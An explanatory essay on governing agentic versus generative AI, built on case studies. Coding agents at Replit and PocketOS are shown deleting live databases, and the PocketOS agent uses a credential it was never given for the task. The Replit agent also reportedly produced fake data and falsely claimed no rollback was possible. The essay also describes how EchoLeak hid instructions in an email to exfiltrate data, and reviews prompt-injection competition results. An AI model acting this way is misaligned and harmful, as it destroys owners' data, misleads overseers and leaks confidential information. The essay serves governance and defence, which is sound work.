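# How the risks of agentic AI differ from those of generative AI, and how far earlier governance experience carries over

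## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request and leaves any action to a person. Agentic AI systems, or AI agents, use the same kind of model but also choose and carry out actions to reach a goal someone has set, using software tools such as a database, an email account or a command line. Governance means the rules and checks by which an organisation decides which AI systems its staff may use, what they may use them for, and who is responsible for the results. Organisations that wrote such rules for generative AI now have to decide how far those rules work for agents. That depends on the assumptions behind the rules, which are easiest to see in a case where the rules failed.

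### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government can suspend a jobseeker's welfare payments. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it on 14 August, the same day as its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Eight days later a journalist from the Australian Financial Review passed on a welfare academic's complaint that several of the report's sources were wrong.

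The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, who has written on the Australian constitution, but she confirmed that neither exists. At least six footnotes cited one of them. In a second enquiry, among the emails that DEWR (2025) later released, the journalist asked about a quotation from "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a Federal Court order. The judge's name is Davies, and according to the journalist the order has no such paragraphs.

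Deloitte (2025) explained the citation errors in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. At the end of the project, its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the source list and draft citations in the house style. Deloitte's own investigation confirmed that the tools had produced the errors. The department's deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), then demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. The Greens reported in a press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), that Finance officials had told a Senate hearing of a refund in that amount on a $440,000 contract. The refund was about 22 per cent of the contract's value.

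People could have caught the errors before anyone relied on the report. On 1 July, three days before delivery, a DEWR official emailed Deloitte a list of footnotes whose links led nowhere or contained stray spaces. The official treated these as formatting faults and raised no doubt about any source. After the complaint, department staff went through the footnotes one at a time and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to find". They also found real works with the wrong authors' names, and a parliamentary report credited to the wrong committee. This check took no knowledge of AI, and the same staff could have done it in July. Nearly six weeks then passed before the finished text was published.

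Deloitte's first corrections also raised some doubt. They replaced a non-existent 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on social security with her real 2014 article on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office and a second source, so it's hard to see what the original sentence was based on. Still, the remedy was a new document. Deloitte sent the revised report on 26 September and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further round of corrections in February 2026.

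### What a generative AI programme contains, and what it assumes

Deloitte did have a generative AI programme, and the correspondence gives a fair picture of what one looks like from the inside.

- **Approved tools.** Staff had MyAssist, an in-house system that Deloitte ran in its own private cloud.
- **Data rules.** Training covered which data staff could use and how to keep it confidential.
- **Review of outputs.** The same training told staff to check every output against its source materials.
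- **Disclosure.** Internal policy required staff to tell the client about AI use. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged not following it, and she disputed Deloitte's claim to have told the department what caused the errors.
- **Vendor and system checks.** For a separate job, the analysis of computer code, Deloitte set out the proposed AI tools and their risks. The department consented after an internal assessment, and it licensed and hosted the tool itself.

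One consultancy is only one example, but a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, also suggests that many organisations' AI policies focus on the outputs of generative AI.

Deloitte gave two accounts of how the review failed. In the September letter it wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology of 14 October signed by its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". On the first account the check was poor, and on the second it was partly or wholly skipped. Either way, the rule was sound, because anyone who had looked for the Crawford books in a library catalogue would have found nothing.

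Rules like these rest on three assumptions. The main one is that a person acts on the output. Review works because text has no effect until someone publishes it, signs it or follows its advice, so a reviewer can check it first.

Programmes also assume that each session is independent of the others. If a chatbot invents a book on Monday, the error stays in that conversation, so an organisation can check outputs one by one without asking what the system has retained from earlier sessions.

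The last assumption is that the approved system stays the same. Deloitte's letter names GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as the models behind MyAssist, and an approval of named models is meaningful only while those models are in use. This assumption never held strictly, since vendors sometimes replace the model behind a product, but an organisation can usually learn of a replacement and test again.

Nothing in the correspondence suggests that any of the three failed in the Deloitte case. Staff had the text in front of them and used it without checking it properly.

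### How an agent works

A generative model takes in text and produces text, even inside an agent. The difference is the software around it, called scaffolding, which gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains such a request, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the research by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), bases its definition on this loop. An agent receives a high-level goal from a person and breaks it into smaller tasks. It acts through tools, observes the results, updates its plan and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The survey adds that people check on the system far less often than it acts.

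Suppose a customer emails a shop to complain that it charged her twice. An employee pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a reply. The chatbot only drafts the text, which apologizes and promises a refund. The employee then opens the payment record, decides whether the customer is right, issues the refund and sends the message.

Now suppose the shop gives an agent access to the mailbox, the payment system and the customer records, and an employee asks it to clear the day's billing complaints.

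1. The model produces a plan: read the complaint, look up the payments, refund any duplicate, reply.
2. It requests a search of the customer's payments, and the scaffolding runs the search.
3. The result comes back, two charges of $80 on the same day, and joins the text the model reads next.
4. The model requests a refund of $80. The payment system pays it and returns a confirmation.
5. Two more turns of the loop update the customer's record and send her the reply. The agent opens the next complaint.

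Suppose, though, that the customer had placed two identical orders and forgotten one. In the chatbot version, the draft contains a false sentence, and an employee who opens the payment record can see two order numbers. In the agent version, the shop has already paid out money it did not owe. Its records also show a duplicate charge that never happened, which could mislead the agent or a colleague who uses them later. The model makes the same mistake in both versions, but only the chatbot version gives a person the chance to catch it before the shop pays. Syed and colleagues likewise write that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and can repeat it before anyone notices.

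The shop could bring a person back into the process by requiring an employee to approve every refund, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The law firm on Mondaq recommends such "stop points" for actions that affect consumers, expose the company to significant loss, involve sensitive information or are hard to undo. Approving proposed payments, possibly dozens in a morning, is a different job from reading a letter before sending it.

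### Where the line falls

The US government defines agents by the same feature. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding software that equips it with tools to take "a range of discretionary actions". The request covers only systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It therefore excludes ordinary chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act on their own.

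Other definitions differ on which systems count as agents. An assistant that needs a person's approval for every step is an agent under CAISI's definition but not under Syed and colleagues', because it is checked as often as it acts. Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), goes further and requires that the system reflect on outcomes and adapt its internal state, which would exclude many products sold as agents. An organisation that writes "agents need extra approval" into its policy should therefore state which definition it means.

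The boundary is gradual in practice too. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a continuum from content to action. Coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex can explain a program, edit its files and run commands, all in the same window. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an agent at Alibaba that resolves some standardised customer-service chats by itself while human staff handle the rest. Supervisors can take over a chat the agent has started. A change in settings can also move a product along the continuum. An email assistant that only drafts becomes an agent, by CAISI's definition, when an administrator lets it choose and send messages by itself, even though the product name and vendor contract stay the same.

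Many agents in commercial use have limited autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), a study by researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere, drew on a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems and on 20 interview-based case studies. It found that 68 per cent of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The field changes quickly, so this figure may be out of date, and an agent can still make a harmful mistake within ten steps, such as paying the wrong refund.

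For governance, then, a product's label matters less than what its account can do. The law firm on Mondaq describes a shift from asking "Is the output acceptable?" to asking what the organisation has allowed the system to do on its behalf.

### Three meanings of "self-learning"

Vendors often describe agents as learning from experience. The phrase can refer to three mechanisms, with very different consequences for anyone who has to approve the system. Two of them, updates to stored memory and updates to the model's decision-making, are easy to confuse. Qi and colleagues, for example, put both in a single stage of their workflow called "Learn".

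An agent can adapt within a session because each result joins the text that the model reads next. If one database returns an error, for example, the agent can try another. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed, and the adaptation disappears when the session ends. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the software has to condense the earlier part. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which agents carried out research and wrote it up. In three of them, after the software had condensed the conversation, the agent treated a message it had already answered as a new one and extended its own deadline. The longest extension was 260 seconds, so the extensions did no harm, but the record the agent was working from had changed partway through the job.

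**Stored memory and tools.** An agent can behave differently from one session to the next because it reads material saved earlier, such as a file of notes, a database of past cases, or a script or workflow. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that run machine-learning experiments continuously for a large recommendation system. The engineers steer them by editing files that the agents read. After one agent tried eight adjustments to the training method and none worked, the engineers added that direction to a list headed "What Didn't Work" and pointed the agent towards other model designs. Such edits took effect on the agent's next iteration, without a pause. People wrote that entry, but an agent with permission to edit its own notes can change its later behaviour in the same way. These changes involve no retraining or vendor release, so a process triggered by a new version number will miss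 them. Stored memory can also carry information where it does not belong. Syed and colleagues give the illustrative example of an agent that brings up one user's health data in a later session.

The developer retrains the model's weights on records of the agent's work and deploys the result, so staff then use a different model from the one the organisation tested.

Every agent has the first of these, since the loop cannot run without it. Retraining is much less common. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 70 per cent of the systems relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of tuning weights. The other 30 per cent is an upper limit on retraining, because it may include models that were tuned once before launch and never retrained on their own use. Stored memory is harder to count. Syed and colleagues report that most agents have some version of a memory system, but their category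 includes the temporary context of a single session. Stored memory is a standard design option, and an organisation can't tell from the word "agent" whether a product has it. When a vendor advertises self-learning, an organisation can usefully ask where the learning is kept and who can inspect or erase it.

### Five differences

Much of the risk from agents already exists in ordinary chat systems. Qi and colleagues point to harmful content, deception and bad advice, and argue that agents make the consequences more severe and extend them. CAISI noted that some organisations already protect agents with established security practices, including least privilege, which gives an account only the permissions its task requires. But in January 2026 the agency was still asking how updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software or non-agentic AI, and how much progress anyone has made in undoing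 an agent's unwanted actions.

The older data rules are hardest to apply to an agent's access. They depend on an employee deciding what the system sees, for example by pasting in one email rather than sharing the whole mailbox. An agent routinely reads what its account permits, including text from strangers. Zhang and colleagues argue that defences designed for systems that take an input and return an output do not transfer cleanly to models that can fetch outside data and act on it.

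Review is weaker when an agent works for a long time, even if every step looks harmless. The research agents that mistook an old message for a new one worked for between 6.5 and 11.7 hours before producing a draft, and the logs show no requests for permission. Syed and colleagues warn that interacting agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one alone, but most approval processes assess one product at a time.

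Syed and colleagues also sort uses into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. They put drafting that a person reviews in the lowest tier and managing financial accounts in the second highest. The tiers are based on their own judgement rather than measurement. They warn that trouble starts when an organisation applies the safeguards of the low tier to the higher ones, as a company would if it extended its chatbot policy to an agent with access to the payment system.

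| Difference | Generative AI | Agent | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A person reads the output and decides what to do with it | Software carries out the action the model requests | A person acts on the output |
| Access | An employee chooses what to enter | The agent can read and change whatever its account permits | An employee decides what the system sees |
| Duration | One answer, then the reader's turn | Many steps, sometimes hours of work, between checks | A person can check each output before anything follows from it |
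| Change through use | The conversation ends and the system is as before | Stored notes, saved workflows or retraining alter later behaviour | Each session stands alone, and the approved system stays the same |
| Many agents at once | One person uses one tool | Agents pass text and tasks to one another | Approving each system separately is enough |

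## A coding agent deletes a live database (Replit, 2025)

Replit runs an online service in which people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes the code, runs it and sets up the database. In July 2025 the agent deleted a user's live database, although the user said he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

### What happened in July 2025

The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) recounts his posts. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan and called the service addictive. The next day he complained that the agent had been producing fake data and fake reports that hid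 its bugs.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. His company, SaaStr, reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and wrote that the agent had run destructive commands after some database queries returned no results.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced messages about panicking, violating an instruction to wait for human approval, and "a catastrophic failure on my part". These messages are poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates such text afterwards, from a conversation that already contains the user's accusations.

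The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, reported on 19 July that it had worked, and went back to building. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit. He wrote that the agent broke another freeze seconds after that post.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that day that the agent, while working "in development", had deleted data from the "production" database, and he called this unacceptable. Production is the live system that customers use, and development is where engineers build and test. Replit had used one database for both. This made changes simpler, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit engineering post.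 Over the weekend the company had started giving apps a separate database for each. Masad also announced work on a chat-only mode for planning and, as NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

It's hard to judge how clearly Lemkin worded the freeze. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that he had not posted his exact prompts, and accounts differ on what his eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them to the freeze, while The Register quotes him mentioning them in a video about other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. The Stack also thought "production" was too grand a word for a project he had put together so quickly. Masad's statement that an agent working in development deleted production data doesn't depend on how the freeze was worded.

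### Instructions and permissions

Lemkin's freeze was a text instruction that the model had to interpret alongside code, error messages and query results. A clear instruction makes a destructive command less likely, but no software in Lemkin's project checked the command against the instruction before running it.

A permission, by contrast, takes effect when a command reaches the database. The database software checks which account sent the command and what that account may do. If the account may only read, a command to delete a table fails with an error. The check is unaffected by the wording of the prompt or by whether the command resulted from a model's mistake or from hostile text in an email.

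A coding agent can't do its job with read-only access everywhere, because it has to create, change and delete tables while it builds. Least privilege therefore requires two databases, one that the agent can change freely and one that it cannot change. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now edit the development database but not the production database, and it views live data through a read-only copy. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on smaller companies, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose something similar for office work. Their "read-first" agent can search, compare and draft but cannot write to company systems. They also want each agent to have its own identity and credentials that the company can revoke, instead of a shared account or an employee's login.

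With controls like these, an administrator can impose a freeze by revoking the agent's write access. SaaStr wrote that Replit's architecture at the time made a true freeze impossible, and doubted that the chat-only mode would fully solve the problem.

Users can still lose live data under Replit's new design. When a user publishes an update, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. But if the user has renamed a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the column's data is lost. The agent can no longer delete live data by itself, so much of the protection now depends on how carefully the user reads the publishing screen.

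### What a reviewer could have caught

Reviewing outputs could not have saved the database, because the output that deleted it was a command, which the software ran without waiting for anyone to read it. Lemkin found out afterwards, and in one of his first posts he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". By then, a reviewer could only have worked out what had happened.

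The agent's statement about recovery was a different kind of error, and the old rule about checking outputs would have worked well against it. Like the invented books in Deloitte's report, the statement was false, and Lemkin could have checked it against a source. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit (2025) had announced previews of saved checkpoints two months earlier. SaaStr wrote that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

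### How much can be undone

Lemkin recovered his data, so the deletion did far less harm than he first feared. This suggests measuring the risk of an agent's actions by how much of the damage people can undo, how much effort and money that takes, and how long they have to do it.

Replit's guide, as quoted in The Stack, warned that a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint. For a prototype a few days old, that might mean losing an afternoon's work. A busy shop would lose every genuine order placed since the checkpoint, and the losses would grow until someone noticed the error.

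Suppose the shop with the refund agent takes 200 orders a day and keeps a year's worth, 73,000 orders, in one table. Staff need five minutes to rebuild each order from payment records and emails. The shop saves a backup every midnight in an account that the agent cannot reach, and restoring it takes an hour. These figures are invented.

| Error | What staff do | Staff time | When it is too late |
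|---|---|---|---|
| A false sentence in a draft reply | Correct the draft | 2 minutes | When someone sends it |
| A wrong address in a customer's record | Copy the old address from the change log | 5 minutes | When the next parcel leaves |
| The orders table deleted at 3 p.m., with a separate backup | Restore the midnight copy and rebuild the day's 120 orders | 11 hours | When the backup expires, say after 30 days |
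| The same deletion, without a separate backup | Rebuild all 73,000 orders | About 6,080 hours | At once, for details recorded nowhere else |

The last figure is roughly three years of full-time work for one person. The agent makes the same mistake in both deletions, but the backup reduces the recovery work by a factor of about 550. A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal this difference. Before deploying an agent, the shop can measure it by deleting a copy of the table and timing the restore.

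The wrong address, which looks trivial in the table, is easy to fix only if somebody notices it. Staff will notice a missing orders table within minutes, but they may not notice a wrong address until a parcel is lost. Some actions also cannot be undone with a backup, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

### PocketOS, April 2026

A deletion the following year at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, shows how far these controls had spread. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates it to 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system.

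1. The agent ran into a login problem, a mismatch of credentials.
2. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that programs use like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
3. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too.

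The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete data. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

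Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. Railway explained on its technical blog that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, which people use, but that a deletion made through its API, which programs use, took effect immediately. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Railway was still working on how customers limit what a token can do, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

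PocketOS and Lemkin lacked the same central control, because in both cases the agent could use credentials with far more power than its task required. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the token also worked outside it. It also had written project rules, which Crane says the agent broke. He concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS was in a worse position to recover than Lemkin, who had a working rollback from the start.

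Crane wrote as an angry customer, before the data came back, and he blames Cursor and Railway much more than his own company's decision to leave a token in a file. But Railway's change to its API supports his description of the immediate deletion. He also points to a bug in a mode meant to stop the agent from making changes, which a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. Software restrictions can fail too, so an organisation should test them before relying on them.

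Such accidents still happen with newer models. In a Russian news report from July, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, Antipov (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. News reports like these don't show how often agents delete data, because nobody reports the sessions that go well.

### Was this just a failure to separate test and live systems?

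One view is that Replit's only mistake was to skip a standard precaution, since software teams have long kept test and live systems apart. Much supports this view. Separation was the first fix on Masad's list, and SaaStr agreed that it would have prevented the deletion entirely. A careless employee or a faulty script with the same access could have destroyed the same data. Access control, tested backups and change control (the rule that someone assesses a change before it takes effect) already covered the danger, and none of them was invented for AI.

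I think the objection is right about prevention, but it leaves out how the deletions came about.

Nobody had asked for a deletion. A script deletes only what its author programmed it to delete, but these agents chose the command themselves, one after an empty query and the other after a login problem. A company therefore has to check what an agent's credentials allow, because it can't identify the dangerous actions from the task description.

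The agent at PocketOS also made an old weakness much more dangerous. The token was already in an unrelated file and gave more access than anyone realised. An employee with a login problem would probably have asked a colleague before searching other files for a password, and many companies depend on that unwritten habit. An agent that can search every file in seconds removes this protection.

The user's knowledge also mattered. Replit promoted its service with the story of an operations manager who had "0 coding skills". Professional engineers know to ask whether test and live data share a database, but SaaStr wrote that the possibility had never occurred to them. When a product lets people build software without engineers, its default settings have to supply the precautions engineers would take. Lemkin also depended on the agent for information about the damage it had done, and that information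 was wrong.

A governance programme for generative AI could have approved Replit, trained Lemkin to check the code it wrote, and still missed the shared database. To find it, someone had to ask which accounts the agent could use and what each could delete. Security teams routinely ask this about new employees and new software, so a company may already have people who know how to do it, even if they had no part in writing its AI policy.

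## An email that gives orders to an office assistant (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers employees' questions about their emails and files by searching through them. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The employee did not need to click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

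The email contained instructions for Copilot that looked like ordinary business text. In the attack described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee later asks Copilot a routine work question. Copilot searches for material, retrieves the outsider's email along with internal files, and follows the instructions in the email. As soon as the employee's software displays Copilot's answer, it sends internal data to the outsider's server. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document, email or web page as an instruction even though its user did not write it.

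Microsoft gave the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The repair took about five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found related problems in May. Aim waited for the full repair and published its findings on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix, and attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knows of no attack on a customer that used the flaw.

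A company could have followed every rule of a good generative AI programme and still been vulnerable to this attack. Copilot was a mainstream product that the company might well have approved. The employee asked a legitimate question and pasted nothing confidential into it. Checking the answer would have been too late, because the data left when the answer appeared on the screen.

Copilot also had little autonomy. It mainly looked up documents and answered questions, so CAISI's definition of an agent would probably exclude it. The danger came from its access to both confidential files and mail from strangers.

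### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Suppose a shop's website has a search box for customer names and inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

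Developers can rule out SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot, for example for a name, and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats everything in that slot as a name, however the visitor words it.

A language model has no such slot. It receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the email as outside material, or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to work, but the mark is only more text in the sequence, and training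 changes probabilities without setting a firm rule. He thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls coining the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. Official records reinforce the comparison by classing Copilot flaws as command injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, does this for EchoLeak, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) does it for another flaw, from June 2026.

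David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that an organisation has to limit the damage a confused model could do.

### The same email in three settings

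Suppose a construction firm receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. The email contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to find the firm's bid for a new contract and send the bid to an outside address.

An employee pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The chatbot has only the email and the conversation, so it can't find the bid, and it can't send anything. The hostile text can still spoil the summary. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this kind of harm by hiding instructions in documents that models used to produce compliance paperwork. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced falsified content in every trial of attacks designed to cause it. The existing rule of checking outputs against their sources is a reasonable defence here.

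If the firm uses an assistant that can read its files, the assistant may find the bid and include it in an answer. The employee is entitled to see the bid, so this does harm only if the answer can carry it outside the firm. Reddy and Gujral note that displaying Copilot's answer was enough to get data out, even though Copilot couldn't send email by itself.

An agent with its own email account could send the bid itself, so the attacker would not need a flaw in how the software displays answers. If the agent can also pay invoices or run code, the attacker can use the hostile text to request that instead. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that keeps notes between sessions might also save the hostile text and follow it later.

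Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has nothing worth stealing, the attacker can't reach it, or the data can't leave the company.

The rule covers only data theft, so an agent that reads outside mail and can delete files is dangerous even if it has no outward channel. Outward channels are also easy to overlook, as the Copilot case showed. Through ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, a hidden instruction in a Gmail message could lead ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an outside website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the AI service sent the request, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

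### How often the attacks succeed

The largest early measurement came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The organisers used simulated tools to build 44 scenarios that imitated real uses of agents, and ran them on 22 models whose names they hid from participants. One participant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and AISI provided experts for appeals that needed closer review.

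*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4 per cent, succeeded. Every model broke the rules in every scenario at least once, and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Direct attacks, in which the attacker chats with the agent, succeeded in 5.7 per cent of user sessions. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1 per cent, and in 36.8 per cent when the aim was a forbidden action. EchoLeak was an indirect attack. A company that has tested an assistant only by typing hostile requests into the chat window has missed the more dangerous route.

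A second competition tested only indirect attacks. For an attack to succeed, the agent's final message to the user also had to conceal what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and text in a marketing message leads the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

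These lower rates don't prove that agents became safer after 2025, because the scenarios, the models and the test for success all changed. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. An outsider writing to a company would rarely have either advantage, so the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

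Some attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 and reran them on each of the other models. Between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. Using models from several vendors may therefore protect a company less than it expects.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of newer models on a set of indirect attacks from a Gray Swan competition. The comparison gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

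| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

One reason for caution is that Anthropic was testing its rivals' models. Low scores may also partly reflect training on similar attacks. Gray Swan gives each laboratory the attacks on its own models, and developers train on such material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists prompt-injection tasks from Gray Swan among its training data. Still, OpenAI's own tests produced similar results for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks on it succeeded, against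 about 0.05 per cent of direct ones. Anthropic's figure for a single indirect attempt on the same model is 3.1 per cent.

An attacker can send the same company many emails, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. The measured success rate rises from 3.1 per cent for a single attempt to 20 per cent for 15 attempts, more than six times as high. If each attempt were independent, the rate for 15 would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38 per cent. The measured rate is lower, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack and others fail easily.

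Results also depend on how strong the attacks are. In the competition, only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. For another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt and 63 per cent within 100 attempts.

An attack can disrupt a model's work even when it fails to take control. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, attackers took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4 per cent of runs, but the model completed 52.6 per cent of its assigned tasks under attack, down from 75.0 per cent without one.

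### Limiting what an agent can combine

Least privilege is a necessary defence, but a company that checks permissions one at a time can miss the risk of combining them. The shop's refund agent from the first section has to read complaints from strangers, look up customer records and send replies. The task requires each of these permissions, but together they could let a stranger get other customers' data.

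David C recommends fixed software restrictions on what the system can do, instead of relying on the model to refuse. He also passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails the shop has no right to search its customer records, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to search them either.

The shop could apply this by splitting the work.

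1. One model reads the complaint and can only fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list.
2. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the sender's email address and looks up the payment.
3. If the records show a duplicate charge, the software refunds it to the original card, up to the amount paid, and sends a standard reply.

A hostile email could still make the model choose the wrong reason or order number. It could not obtain another customer's records or send money to a new account, because no step allows either action. Microsoft has built a system called FIDES on a related principle, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. FIDES controls how information may flow through an agent, using rules that don't depend on the model's judgement.

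Some recent results suggest that such restrictions will matter less as products improve. Anthropic tested agents that operate a web browser against attacks in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 when the product's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal because OpenAI said in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

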